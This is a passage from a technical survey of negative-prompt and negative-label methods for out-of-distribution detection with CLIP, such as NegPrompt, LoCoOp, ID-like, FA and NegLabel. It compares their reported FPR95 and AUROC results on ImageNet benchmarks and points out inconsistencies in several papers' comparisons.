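Li and colleagues also varied the image encoder, the number of negative prompts and the training procedure. The baseline for these 2024 experiments has an FPR95 of 25.86%, so the detection figures below should be compared with that rather than with the 23.01% version. The baseline's figures on all four OOD sets are identical to those of a version trained on images of only the first 100 ImageNet classes. The only difference is in accuracy, which the paper reports as 72.1% for the baseline and 71.9% for the 100-class version.

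| Version | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: ViT-B/16, two negative prompts, two stages | 25.86% | 93.76% |
| One negative prompt | 27.46% | 92.73% |
| ViT-B/32 image encoder | 27.56% | 93.37% |
| ResNet-101 image encoder | 50.35% | 88.04% |
| ResNet-50 image encoder | 57.19% | 85.70% |
| Both kinds of prompt trained in one stage | 90.07% | 80.23% |

NegPrompt's performance depends little on the number of negative prompts but heavily on the image encoder. With a ResNet, an older type of network, it accepts about twice as many OOD images.

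Training everything at once ruins the method. ID accuracy also drops to 62.8%, below the 67.0% that Li and colleagues report for CLIP without any training, so the positive prompt must be getting worse too. The negative-positive loss is a likely cause. It falls when the two texts move closer together, so if the positive prompt isn't frozen, training can lower the loss by moving the positive text towards the negative one.

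Sharing the vectors saves parameters but not much computation. For ImageNet-1K, the text encoder still processes 2,000 negative texts at every update, compared with 3,000 for LSN. In 2024, training on the same type of graphics card took 443 minutes for NegPrompt, 341 for CoOp and 475 for LoCoOp. NegPrompt's saving over LoCoOp, which the paper calls large, is about 7%. Testing took 3 minutes for both NegPrompt and CoOp, because the text vectors are fixed after training.

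### Why a shared negative prompt failed in LSN

NegPrompt and the failed experiment by Nie and colleagues both put shared vectors in front of ID class names but otherwise have little in common.

| | Shared negative prompt in the LSN experiment | NegPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random vectors | Copies of the positive prompt |
| Target for a photo of a dog | Match the negative text for "dog" least | Match all negative texts equally |
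| Link to the positive texts in training | None | Negative texts stay close to them |
| Score | Negative texts alone | Positive and negative texts together |
| FPR95 in 2024 | 81.27% on ImageNet-100 | 23.01% on ImageNet-1K |

The two FPR95 figures are hard to compare, if only because they come from different scores. The 81.27% measures negative texts without a positive prompt, and there is no such figure for NegPrompt. In the rerun, NegPrompt's negative prompts did not help on average, yet FPR95 stayed at 37.34% because the score still relied mostly on the positive prompt. A poor negative prompt can evidently go unnoticed in NegPrompt's score.

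Even good NegPrompt vectors could fail under LSN's score, which treats a low minimum softmax value over the negative texts as a sign of an ID image. If NegPrompt's separation loss reached its minimum, an ID image would match all $C$ negative texts equally. The smallest softmax value would then be $1/C$, the highest possible, and the image would look as unfamiliar as any image can. This follows from the formulas, so the LSN experiment doesn't show whether shared vectors are useless in general.

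Another difference is that LSN's loss requires a shared prompt to reverse the effect of every class name, whereas NegPrompt's separation loss only requires it to cancel that effect. Cancelling should be easier for a frozen encoder that handles negation badly, because vectors that outweigh the class name would be enough. This is a plausible conjecture, but neither group tested it directly by training a shared prompt with the other's loss.

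The evidence about the link to the positive texts is better. Removing the negative-positive loss raised FPR95 only from 23.01% to 27.06%, which suggests that this loss is not why the shared prompt worked. However, the negative prompts still started as copies of the positive one, and 10 or 15 passes of training may not have moved them far from it. Li and colleagues report no version that, like LSN, starts from random vectors.

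Nie and colleagues tentatively suggested that a shared prompt can't capture the diversity of negative features, but later results count against that as a general rule. NegPrompt reached 27.46% in 2024 with a single shared negative prompt. Zhu and colleagues repeated the claim in 2025, but their own method adjusts all negative texts with one shared transformation, and it did better than a version with a separate transformation for each class.

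They also trained a shared negative prompt of about 2,000 numbers that reached an FPR95 of 24.21% on ImageNet-1K. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompt is placed before words chosen to be unlike the ID classes, so it never has to turn "cat" into "not a cat". The same words also reach 25.40% without training.

The 2024 rerun comes closest to a direct comparison of the finished methods. It is biased in LSN's favour because LSN used LoCoOp's positive prompt, which had done better than CoOp's.

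| Method | FPR95, 1 image per class | AUROC, 1 image | FPR95, 16 images per class | AUROC, 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 42.38% | 90.63% | 35.09% | 91.99% |
| NegPrompt | 62.08% | 81.13% | 37.34% | 90.57% |
| LSN with LoCoOp | 51.47% | 87.84% | 39.58% | 91.53% |

With 16 images per class, NegPrompt has a lower FPR95 than LSN, but LSN has a higher AUROC. With one image per class, NegPrompt is clearly worse on both measures, even though it learns 1,500 times fewer parameters for its negative prompts. The number of parameters therefore can't be the only reason LSN does badly with few images. One image per class may contain too little information about what the class is not, whether the classes share vectors or have their own.

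## Finding negative examples when no outlier images are available

LSN and NegPrompt use pictures of the other ID classes, such as dogs and trucks, to learn what a cat is not. Other researchers have looked for negative examples that more closely resemble real outliers. Several take them from the training photos, because a photo of a dog usually also shows grass, a fence or a sofa. Others start from text, such as words for unrelated things or descriptions from a language model.

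### Background patches as outliers

CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder divides a picture into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and can produce a vector for each patch, as well as one for the whole image. *LoCoOp* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses the patch vectors to find the background of each training image. It ranks the 1,000 ImageNet classes by how well they match each patch, and treats the patch as out-of-distribution if the image's true class is not in the top 200.

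LoCoOp has no negative prompts. It trains a positive prompt as CoOp does and adds a second loss for the background patches:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CoOp} - 0.25\,H(p_j)$$

Here $p_j$ denotes the class probabilities of background patch $j$, and $H$ is their entropy, which is largest when all classes are equally likely. For a patch of grass, each of the 1,000 classes should have a probability of 0.001. Miyai and colleagues argue that CoOp alone pulls the text for a dog breed towards everything in the dog photos, including the grass, so a picture of an empty meadow later gets a high score for that breed.

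However, the grass can have equal probabilities across the classes and still match their names well because, as with MCM, adding the same amount to every similarity doesn't change the probabilities. Similarly, Chen, Fang and Xue point out in *Intra-Image Mining and Symmetric Maximum Concept Matching for Few Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* that LoCoOp has no negative texts for the grass to match, so its loss doesn't directly push the grass away from the class names.

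LoCoOp works best with a score called GL-MCM, which adds to MCM the highest softmax value that any single patch gets for any class, so even an object that takes up a small part of the picture can raise the score. The table gives average FPR95 on the ImageNet-1K test in 2023, with 16 training images per class for CoOp and LoCoOp.

| Prompt | MCM score | GL-MCM score |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, no training | 42.82% | 35.47% |
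| CoOp | 36.83% | 30.67% |
| LoCoOp | 33.98% | 28.66% |

The background loss lowered FPR95 by 2 to 3 points compared with CoOp, while changing the score lowered it by 5 to 7. On Textures, though, the patch term raised CoOp's FPR95 from 39.33% to 43.13%.

### Patches that show the object after all

LoCoOp's rule for finding background makes mistakes. If a dog is playing with a tennis ball, the patch with the ball won't have the dog's breed among its top 200 classes, so LoCoOp treats it as OOD, even though "tennis ball" is an ImageNet class. LoCoOp can also treat parts of the dog as OOD. *Self-Calibrated Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) shows many examples where much of the supposed background belongs to the object. The mistakes were worse in images whose correct class got a low probability, and LoCoOp was worse at detecting OOD images when trained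 on such images.

The remedy, Self-Calibrated Tuning or SCT, keeps LoCoOp's patches but changes how much each loss counts. With $p$ for the probability of the image's correct class, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{SCT} = (1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda\,p\,\mathcal{L}_{OOD}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the classification loss and $\mathcal{L}_{OOD}$ the background loss. If the model gives the correct class of a dog photo a probability of 0.9, the background loss gets a weight of 0.9 (times $\lambda$) and the classification loss a weight of 0.1. At a probability of 0.2, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so the photo mainly serves to improve classification.

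With 16 images per class, SCT lowered average FPR95 from LoCoOp's 29.47% to 26.47% in 2024. Using only one of the two weights gave 28.94% at best. In a 2025 rerun for *FA*, the improvement was smaller, from 28.94% to 27.27%. SCT doesn't check individual patches, so a misidentified leg still counts almost fully if the model is confident about the photo as a whole.

The 2024 SCT experiments also make LoCoOp's advantage over CoOp look larger than it is. They list CoOp at 35.09%, which is close to its earlier result with MCM and far from its result with GL-MCM. The comparison apparently uses MCM for CoOp and GL-MCM for LoCoOp, so most of the 5.6-point gap probably comes from the different scoring methods.

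### A dog on grass, cut into 256 crops

Bai, Han and colleagues (2023), in *ID-like Prompt Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, wanted outliers that are hard to tell from ID images, such as a wolf when the ID class is "dog". Their method, ID-like, takes 256 random crops from each training image of a dog and measures how well each matches "a photo of a dog". It uses the 32 best matches as extra dog images and the 32 worst as outliers, and discards the rest.

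For a photograph of a dog on grass, the result might look like this, with invented similarities:

| Crop | Similarity to "a photo of a dog" | Rank | Used as |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog's head | 0.29 | 3 | dog |
| The whole dog | 0.28 | 20 | dog |
| The dog's back and some grass | 0.23 | 130 | not used |
| A leg against the grass | 0.18 | 230 | outlier |
| Grass only | 0.15 | 250 | outlier |

The grass is a reasonable outlier, but the leg is not, because it belongs to a dog. The leg is included because ID-like takes 32 outliers from every photograph, however much of it the dog fills. If only 12 of the 256 crops miss the dog completely, at least 20 of the 32 outliers must show part of the dog.

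The outliers train 100 negative prompts. These contain no class names, and all classes share them. With $s_k$ for the similarity to the text of class $k$ and $n_c$ for the similarity to negative text $c$, the score is the share of the total that goes to the ID classes:

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau} + \sum_c e^{n_c/\tau}}$$

Training raises the probability of "dog" for the crops of the head and the whole dog, and lowers $S$ for the crops of the leg and the grass. A third loss keeps the negative texts different from one another.

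If the negative prompts learn to match legs, pictures that prominently show a dog's legs get lower scores. Accepting 95% of ID images then requires a lower threshold, which also lets in more OOD images.

The choice of loss may limit this damage. Bai and colleagues give two versions for the outliers, $-\log(1-S)$ and $\log S$. Minimizing either one lowers $S$, but the first pushes on each crop with a strength proportional to $S$, and the second with a strength proportional to $1-S$. Suppose $S$ is 0.9 for the leg, which still looks like part of a dog, and 0.2 for the grass. The first version pushes the leg with a strength of 0.9 and the grass with 0.2, while the second pushes them with 0.1 and 0.8. The second version therefore has little effect on crops that clearly resemble an ID class, which may be why Bai and colleagues found that it trained the prompts better.

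### How well the crops work

In 2023, with four images per class, ID-like had an average FPR95 of 26.08%, compared with 38.24% for LoCoOp. These averages leave out SUN, on which ID-like did worse (42.03%) than both LoCoOp (33.06%) and CoOp (37.06%). With SUN included, the averages are 30.07% and 36.95%, so ID-like's lead shrinks from 12 points to 7. The LoCoOp figures also appear to use the MCM score instead of the more favourable GL-MCM.

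Bai and colleagues justify leaving SUN out by reporting that 145 of the 400 SUN images they checked showed an ImageNet class. If that sample is representative, even a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 34% on SUN, because it should accept those pictures. A detector with a much lower figure would be rejecting pictures of ImageNet classes. These pictures don't fully explain ID-like's result, though, since its 42% is above 34%. Bai and colleagues also suggest that the crops tend to contain textures, plants and animals, which are closer to the images in Textures and iNaturalist than to the whole scenes in SUN and Places.

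Much of ID-like's improvement comes from its score. In 2023 tests, the learned positive prompts alone had an FPR95 of 49.28% on the three remaining sets, which is worse than untrained MCM. Adding the negative texts to MCM's denominator lowered this to 42.51%, and replacing the best class's score with the sum over all classes lowered it to 26.08%. With a thousand class names, many for similar animals, an ID image often matches several names well, and the sum counts all of these matches as evidence that the image is ID.

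ID-like did worse in later reruns. With 16 images per class, its FPR95 was 32.12% in the 2024 SCT experiments and 41.18% in the 2025 rerun for *FA*. In the 2025 rerun, its FPR95 was lower with one image per class (36.36%) than with 16. In the 2024 experiments, adding SCT's weights to ID-like lowered its FPR95 to 26.17%, but AUROC fell slightly, from 92.14% to 91.44%.

Preparing the crops also takes a lot of compute. With four images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the image encoder has to process over a million crops.

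### Collecting pictures for negative words

*LAPT* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses separate pictures as outliers instead of parts of ID images. It starts from the class names and a list of negative labels from NegLabel, a training-free method that picks words unlike the class names. LAPT searches about 60 million web images for pictures that match each class name and negative label. It keeps a picture if the picture's similarity to the label is above 0.3, a high value for CLIP, and otherwise uses an image generator to make one.

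LAPT learns two sets of prompt vectors, one shared by all the class names and one shared by all the negative labels. The main loss is an ordinary classification loss with the negative labels as extra classes, so the method doesn't depend on how CLIP handles words like "not". For example, if "dog" is a class name and "boat" is a negative label, training makes pictures of boats match "boat" better than "dog".

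Two further losses mix vectors. The first blends a picture's vector with its label's vector, which reduces the effect of badly chosen pictures. The second blends an ID picture's vector with a negative picture's vector and mixes the target labels in the same proportions, for example 70% "dog" and 30% "boat". These blends provide training examples between the ID classes and the negative labels.

On the standard ImageNet-1K test, LAPT's average FPR95 was 23.40% in 2024, compared with 25.40% for NegLabel's handwritten prompt, a gain of only 2 points. It helped more with OOD classes close to ImageNet's, where FPR95 fell from 68.18% to 58.94%. (The paper's text gives this gain as 10.76 points, but its results table gives 9.24.) Handwritten prompts are also hard to choose. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the wording could shift FPR95 by more than 10 points, and that "The nice" before a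 label worked better for distant OOD classes, while "a photo of a" worked better for close ones.

### Negative prompts from language models and other datasets

A language model can describe how similar classes differ without using any images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models* (2025) introduces PNPS, a method that first sorts the ID classes into groups such as large carnivores. It then prompts a language model for the features that distinguish a tiger from the wolves, bears, leopards and lions in its group. If the model returns "striped fur", the positive prompt for the tiger becomes "a photo of a tiger, which has striped fur", and the wolf gets the negative prompt "a photo of a wolf, which has no striped fur".

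PNPS's negative prompts differ from LSN's because each one is true of its own class. For example, the negative prompt for wolves is trained to match wolves and not tigers. CLIP handles the word "no" badly, so PNPS passes the text vectors through a trained matrix. A graph neural network then combines the text vectors with those of image patches to produce the final score.

With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, PNPS had an average AUROC of 93.80% with prompts from GPT-4o and between 92.06% and 92.73% with prompts from four other language models. NegPrompt's average was 90.55%. On CIFAR-10, whose classes are closest to the ID classes, the two methods had almost the same FPR95 (49.75% and 49.96%). Most of the benefit seems to come from the graph network, since PNPS without it did slightly worse than CLIPN.

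Fang, Easwaran and Genest (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection*, use class names from other datasets as negative labels. If CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset, for example, a negative label can be "chair" from CIFAR-100. Their method, AMCN, has 50 negative prompts in which the label stays fixed and only the words around it are learned, and another 50 in which the label is learned too. AMCN also learns a separate threshold for each class.

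With one image per class on the ImageNet-1K test, AMCN's FPR95 averages 28.51% across the four test sets, compared with 31.09% for SCT. The paper reports AMCN's average as 30.87%, which doesn't match its four individual results. Almost all of the difference between the methods comes from Textures, where AMCN had an FPR95 of 39.16% and SCT 48.87%. On the other three sets, they were within half a point of each other. Removing the 50 fixed-label prompts raised FPR95 on Textures by only 1.4 points, so the borrowed labels explain little of the gain there.

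### The case for describing the known classes better

*FA* (2025) argues against searching for negative examples at all. Unknown images vary without limit, so the background of a few training photos can't represent them, and a few negative prompts can't capture all the ways they differ from ID images. In a 2023 experiment that supports this, Bai and colleagues trained their prompts with iNaturalist images as outliers instead of the crops. FPR95 was 1.57% on iNaturalist but 81.29% on Textures.

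FA therefore strengthens the description of the ID classes. It starts with two copies of "a photo of a" that all classes share, freezes one and trains the other, which it calls the forced prompt. Let $f_j$ be an image's similarity to the trained text of class $j$, and $o_j$ its similarity to the frozen text. For an image of class $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{FA} = -\log \frac{e^{f_y/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/\tau} + K\sum_j e^{o_j/\tau}}$$

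with $K = 3$. At the start the two texts are identical, so the fraction can't be more than $1/(1+K)$, or 25%. It can exceed 25% only if the image matches the trained text of its class better than the frozen one. FA's premise is that this requires the prompt to pick up features of the class that its name alone doesn't convey. An OOD image lacks those features, so it should match the two texts about equally well.

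The detection score is MCM with both sets of texts in the denominator. Suppose a cat has a similarity of 0.33 to the trained text for "cat" and 0.28 to the frozen one, while a tiger has 0.27 and 0.26. At FA's temperature of 1, and leaving out all other classes, the scores are

$$S(\text{cat}) = \frac{1}{1 + 3e^{-0.05}} \approx 0.259 \qquad S(\text{tiger}) = \frac{1}{1 + 3e^{-0.01}} \approx 0.252$$

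FA is more similar to negative prompts than a reader would expect from its argument. NegPrompt freezes a positive prompt and trains copies of it to match ID images less distinctively, whereas FA trains a copy to match them better. In both methods, the score depends on the difference between two texts for the same class, and FA's frozen text serves as the negative one.

The ablations fit this reading. Replacing FA's loss with ordinary cross-entropy raised FPR95 from 25.68% to 34.29%. Using random vectors instead of "a photo of a" for the frozen prompt raised it to 36.03%, while starting the trained prompt from random vectors raised it only to 26.39%. A sensible frozen prompt therefore matters far more than the trained prompt's starting point. Accuracy on ID images was nearly the same for FA (71.02%) and CoOp (70.99%), so the improvement in detection didn't come from better classification.

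### Results on the usual test and on cleaner ones

The 2025 experiments for *FA* include three OOD datasets (OpenImage-O, NINCO and ImageNet-O) that are harder than the usual four and contain fewer pictures of ImageNet classes. The table gives average FPR95 with 16 images per class. ID-like uses its own score, and the other methods use GL-MCM.

| Method | Four usual OOD sets | Three cleaner OOD sets |
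|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 31.81% | 57.21% |
| LoCoOp | 28.94% | 59.03% |
| SCT | 27.27% | 58.25% |
| ID-like | 41.18% | 72.48% |
| FA | 25.68% | 53.61% |

On the cleaner sets, LoCoOp and SCT did no better than CoOp, which uses no background patches, and ID-like did much worse. This is the best evidence for FA's position, but it is weaker evidence about negative prompts in general, because ID-like is the only method in the table that has them. The paper takes its LSN and NegPrompt results from the 2024 rerun and reports none for either method on the cleaner sets.

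FA's lead on the usual test also doesn't hold on every dataset. FA did better than SCT on Textures, with an FPR95 of 29.50% against 44.17%, but worse on SUN, with 27.65% against 20.00%. The paper attributes the weak SUN result to images of ImageNet classes in that dataset.

FA did especially well on EuroSAT, a set of small satellite images. With EuroSAT as the ID dataset and MCM as the score, FA had an FPR95 of 39.99%, compared with 78.69% for LoCoOp, the best of the other methods.

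### A better choice of negatives

The strongest evidence against FA's position is Intra-Image Mining (IIM), a 2026 method by Chen and colleagues that keeps negative prompts but chooses their training examples differently. IIM ranks the patches of each image by how well they match the image's class, then uses the top $k$ as positive examples and the next $k$ as negative ones, and ignores the rest. Chen and colleagues argue that patches far from the class would only train the negative prompts to detect obvious outliers. IIM also avoids ID-like's million crops, because the encoder processes each image only once.

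With 16 images per class, IIM had an average FPR95 of 21.37%, more than 4 points below FA's. The two figures come from separate papers, and IIM also uses a new score that compares patches with class names in both directions, so the negative prompts may not account for the whole difference. Including SUN also inflates the difference. IIM's FPR95 on SUN was 15.94%, and if the check by Bai and colleagues is representative, a rate that low means IIM rejects many pictures of ImageNet classes. Without SUN, the averages are 23.18% for IIM and 25.03% for FA.

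PNPS offers weaker support for negative prompts. On CIFAR-100, its negative prompts alone worked better than its positive prompts alone. But a negative prompt such as "a wolf, which has no striped fur" also describes a wolf more fully, so this result fits FA's argument equally well.

IIM's success also suggests that misidentified parts of the object may not be the main problem. In the photograph of the dog on grass, the patches that match "dog" best might show the face and chest, and the next best could easily show the legs. IIM would then use the legs as negative examples by design, whereas ID-like does so only when there are too few patches of grass. One possible reason this does little harm is that IIM trains its prompts only on patches and compares the whole image with an untrained prompt. The whole image can therefore still get a high score even if the dog's legs match a negative prompt.

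## Training-free scoring with negative words

LSN, ID-like and IIM use images to learn what lies outside the known classes. NegLabel, which supplies LAPT's negative labels, needs neither images nor training. It assumes that an unfamiliar image will match some ordinary words, out of thousands, better than it matches any class name.

### Picking the words and scoring an image

NegLabel takes its words from WordNet, a large database of English vocabulary. It passes every noun and adjective through CLIP's text encoder, ranks them by their similarity to the ID class names, and keeps about the least similar 15%. For ImageNet-1K, this leaves about 10,000 words.

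A word can resemble one class name and none of the others, so the ranking needs a rule for combining its similarities to all 1,000 class names. NegLabel ranks each word by its similarity to roughly the 50th most similar name, so that a few unusual class names can't rule out useful words. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that ranking by the single most similar name instead raised FPR95 on ImageNet-1K from 25.40% to 26.81%.

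The score has the same form as ID-like's, the share of an image's total match that falls on the ID names, where $n_j$ is now the similarity to negative word $j$:

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{n_j/\tau}}$$

with a temperature of 0.01. Suppose the classes are again "cat", "dog" and "truck", and the list has only two negative words, "jungle" and "violin". The similarities are invented.

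| Image | "cat" | "dog" | "truck" | "jungle" | "violin" | MCM | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (ID) | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Tiger (OOD) | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| Small furry dog (ID) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The tiger matches "jungle" better than "cat", which is enough to lower its score. The small dog's tie between "cat" and "dog" no longer lowers its score, because both similarities count towards the ID share. The NegLabel paper has a real example of this, an ImageNet photo of a husky in a shark costume. CLIP labels it a great white shark and gives similar scores to two breeds of sled dog, but all of these are ID classes, so the ID score stays high.

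### Why the words are split into groups

A long list of negative words can lower an image's score even when each word matches the image only weakly. If the cat photo had a similarity of 0.20 to every word on a list of 10,000, its score would fall to 0.24, although "cat" fits it far better than any of them. NegLabel therefore divides the words into 100 groups of 100, computes a score with each group, and averages the results. This would raise the cat photo's score to 0.97.

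Grouping also limits the damage from a badly chosen word, which can spoil only one of the 100 scores. Similarly, a single good match such as "jungle" would hardly lower the tiger's average, so the method relies on OOD images matching words in many groups. In 2024, grouping lowered FPR95 from 28.19% to 25.40%. Word choice mattered more, since random WordNet words gave 34.69% with the same grouping.

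A simple model explains why more words should help. Suppose an ID image matches each negative word with probability $p_1$ and an OOD image with a higher probability $p_2$. Over $M$ independent words, the expected numbers of matches are $Mp_1$ and $Mp_2$. Measured in standard deviations of the OOD count, the gap between them is

$$\frac{\sqrt{M}\,(p_2 - p_1)}{\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

so four times as many words would double it. But in the 2024 tests, FPR95 fell from 36.14% with 1,000 words to 25.40% with 10,000, then rose to 31.67% with 50,000. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, changed the model to account for this. A longer list has to include words that are closer to the class names, so $p_1$ rises towards $p_2$ and the gap eventually shrinks.

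A larger dictionary doesn't solve the problem. Many of its extra words are rare or abstract and match no picture, which lowers $p_2$. Others are synonyms, such as "cellphone", which adds almost nothing to a list that has "smartphone" because the same images match both. Performance also depends on the source of the words. The 2024 NegLabel paper reports an FPR95 of 30.59% with words from a list of 370,000 English words and 47.78% with titles of English Wikipedia articles, compared with 43.93% for MCM, which uses no negative words.

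### Adjectives joined to broad nouns

Chen, Gao and Xu's method, CSP, instead creates labels that aren't in dictionaries by joining WordNet's adjectives to 14 broad nouns, such as "white creature", "valuable item" and "communal place". A photo of a white peacock can match "white creature" even if "peacock" is missing from the list. CSP ranks these labels the same way NegLabel ranks words, so it may drop "white creature" when "cat" is an ID class.

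The table gives FPR95 on the ImageNet-1K test in 2024. All four versions average several prompt wordings, so the figures differ slightly from NegLabel's own.

| Negative labels | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific names only | 1.40% | 16.63% | 33.90% | 57.62% | 27.39% |
| Specific names and plain adjectives | 1.51% | 16.52% | 32.00% | 47.39% | 24.36% |
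| Specific names and CSP's labels | 1.54% | 13.82% | 29.69% | 25.78% | 17.71% |
| CSP's labels only | 13.94% | 17.58% | 32.43% | 18.74% | 20.67% |

Most of the improvement comes from Textures. The 14 nouns include "pattern", "landscape", "scene" and "vista", which describe the images in Textures, SUN and Places well. Chen and colleagues report that many other sets of nouns also help. However, CSP's advantage was much smaller in *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025), which compared it with NegLabel on four different OOD sets with few or no pictures of ImageNet classes. Average FPR95 was 35.11% for NegLabel and 34.47% for CSP, a difference of 0.6 points instead of 8.

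### When a negative label fits a known class

Ansari and colleagues looked at ImageNet pictures that CSP wrongly rejected and found that each one matched a negative label better than its own class name.

| Picture | Similarity to its class name | Negative label | Similarity to the negative label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daisy | 0.319 | "african daisy" | 0.342 |
| Beach | 0.275 | "costa rica" | 0.315 |
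| Bee on a flower | 0.302 | "tickseed sunflower" | 0.319 |
| Necklace shaped like a leaf | 0.289 | "pinnate-leaved item" | 0.291 |

An African daisy is a kind of daisy, and CLIP tends to score specific names higher than general ones. NegLabel's ranking rule, which CSP also uses, probably makes such errors more common. "African daisy" is very similar to "daisy", but few of the other ImageNet classes are flowers, so its 50th most similar class name is likely to be quite different from it. "Costa rica" probably matches beaches because many beach photos in CLIP's training data have captions that mention the country. In the last two pictures, both labels are correct.

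NegRefine removes the first two kinds of label with a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It prompts the model to check whether each negative label is a proper noun, and then whether the label is a subcategory of any of the ten most similar class names. Ansari and colleagues considered using WordNet's hierarchy for the subcategory check, but it places "african daisy" beside "daisy" instead of under it.

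NegRefine's filter removed 1,749 proper nouns and 307 subcategories from a list of about 8,500 labels. With the rest of the method in place, removing the proper nouns lowered FPR95 by 0.61 points, and removing the much smaller set of subcategories lowered it by 0.88.

For pictures that match two labels, NegRefine tests whether naming both describes the picture better. The similarity of the bee picture to "bee and tickseed sunflower" is 0.344, higher than to either name alone. NegRefine takes the five best class names and the five best negative labels for an image and forms all 25 pairs. With $s_{ij}$ for the similarity to "class $i$ and negative label $j$", the paired score is

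$$S_{MM}(x) = \max_{i,j} \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ij}/\tau} + e^{n_j/\tau}}$$

The final score is NegLabel's score plus $2S_{MM}$. Adding "necklace and" to "pinnate-leaved item" raises the similarity from 0.291 to 0.340, which gives a paired score of 0.99. For one OOD image, the best pair's similarity is only 0.016 higher than the negative label's, which gives a paired score of 0.83.

An image needed a score of at least 0.91 to pass with NegLabel alone, and at least 2.85 out of a maximum of 3 with the combined score. Under the combined threshold, an image whose paired score is near 1 needs a NegLabel score of only about 0.85. An OOD image whose paired score is below about 0.925 can't pass, whatever its NegLabel score.

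On the four cleaner OOD sets, CSP's average FPR95 fell from 34.47% to 31.88% with the filter alone, 31.70% with the paired score alone, and 30.12% with both. The paired score takes more computation because its pairs depend on the image. CLIP's text encoder has to process up to 25 new texts per image, while NegLabel's text vectors are fixed in advance.

### Comparing words with pictures

Ranking words by their similarity to class names compares text with text, but CLIP is trained only to compare images with text. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* that a word can be far from every class name and still match an ID image well. For example, "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, matched a photo of a triceratops better than "triceratops" did.

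The InterNeg method averages the image vectors of 16 training pictures per class and compares each candidate word with these averages. It rejects a word that matches any class's average at least as well as the class's own name does. For example, if the average daisy picture has a similarity of 0.32 to "daisy" and 0.34 to "african daisy", InterNeg rejects "african daisy". This filtering doesn't require a language model. InterNeg then keeps the 2,000 remaining words that are farthest from the pictures of all the classes.

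InterNeg's new selection rule lowered average FPR95 on the usual test only slightly, from 25.40% to 24.12%, and it needs 16,000 labelled images for ImageNet-1K. Xu and colleagues list InterNeg with the zero-shot methods because it doesn't train on ID data, but it is few-shot because it uses ID images.

*Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* takes the opposite approach: it accepts that the list will contain bad words and corrects the score for them. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the dictionary's words fit the ID classes. For a given image, let $\bar u$ be the average of $e^{s/\tau}$ over words from the whole dictionary, and $\bar v$ the average over the words that fit an ID class. The average over the true negatives is then

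$$\bar n = \frac{\bar u - \pi \bar v}{1 - \pi}$$

For a photo of a daisy with $\pi = 0.1$, $\bar u = 2$ and $\bar v = 11$, the correction gives $\bar n = 1$. This removes the half of the apparent match with the dictionary that came from words such as "african daisy". The detection score uses $M\bar n$ in place of NegLabel's sum over negative words.

The method estimates $\bar u$ from typical words, those with many close neighbours among the text vectors, and $\bar v$ from altered versions of the class names' vectors. But $\pi$ is unknown, so the user has to guess it, and in this example any guess above 0.18 would make $\bar n$ negative. The paper proves that the estimation error shrinks as the samples grow, but at a temperature of 0.01 the bound on this error contains a factor of $e^{150}$, so it guarantees nothing in practice.

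*NegAS* (2026), which detects unknown objects within an image, changes the source of the words by prompting a language model for candidate labels. It ranks each candidate by its lowest similarity to any ID label. This is a weak test, because "african daisy" would pass if the ID labels also included something as unrelated as a truck.

### Learning from the images that arrive

A fixed list of negative words can't cover everything a detector will encounter, so several methods use unlabelled test images to adjust their negative examples while the detector is running.

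AdaNeg starts from NegLabel's words and stores the image vectors of test images that it classifies with high confidence. It then compares new images with both the stored vectors and the words. It uses no gradient steps. Ye, Liao and colleagues (2026) object in *TTL* that AdaNeg still relies on a fixed set of labels to decide what to store, so it adapts poorly to OOD images that none of the labels describe.

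TTL drops the word list and trains negative prompts on the test images. Each ID class has one negative prompt, which starts as a copy of the positive prompt, as in NegPrompt. An existing detector first scores the images, and TTL splits the scores into two groups that minimize the variation within each group. It treats images in the lower-scoring group as OOD. Gradient steps then make the negative prompts match those images better and the other images worse.

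Some images in the lower group will be ID, so TTL splits this group again by how well the images match the negative prompts, and a second loss pushes the prompts away from the weaker matches. TTL also stores negative text vectors from earlier batches, keeping those farthest from the class names. The final score combines the existing detector's score with the image's best match among the stored vectors.

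The splitting rule assumes the images include both ID and OOD examples. If every image is ID, the rule still splits them into two groups and labels the lower-scoring one OOD. TTL also gives the two groups equal weight in training, so even a few misjudged images could strongly influence the prompts.

InterNeg adapts too, and most of its improvement comes from adapting. When an image scores below 0.35, InterNeg starts from "a photo of" and some random vectors, and uses gradient steps to find a text vector that matches the image. It adds this vector to the negative texts if the vector passes the same test as the dictionary words. This lowered FPR95 from 24.12% to 14.04%. Xu and colleagues varied the test mix from 100 OOD images per ID image to 1,000 ID images per OOD image, and InterNeg did better than AdaNeg at every ratio tested.

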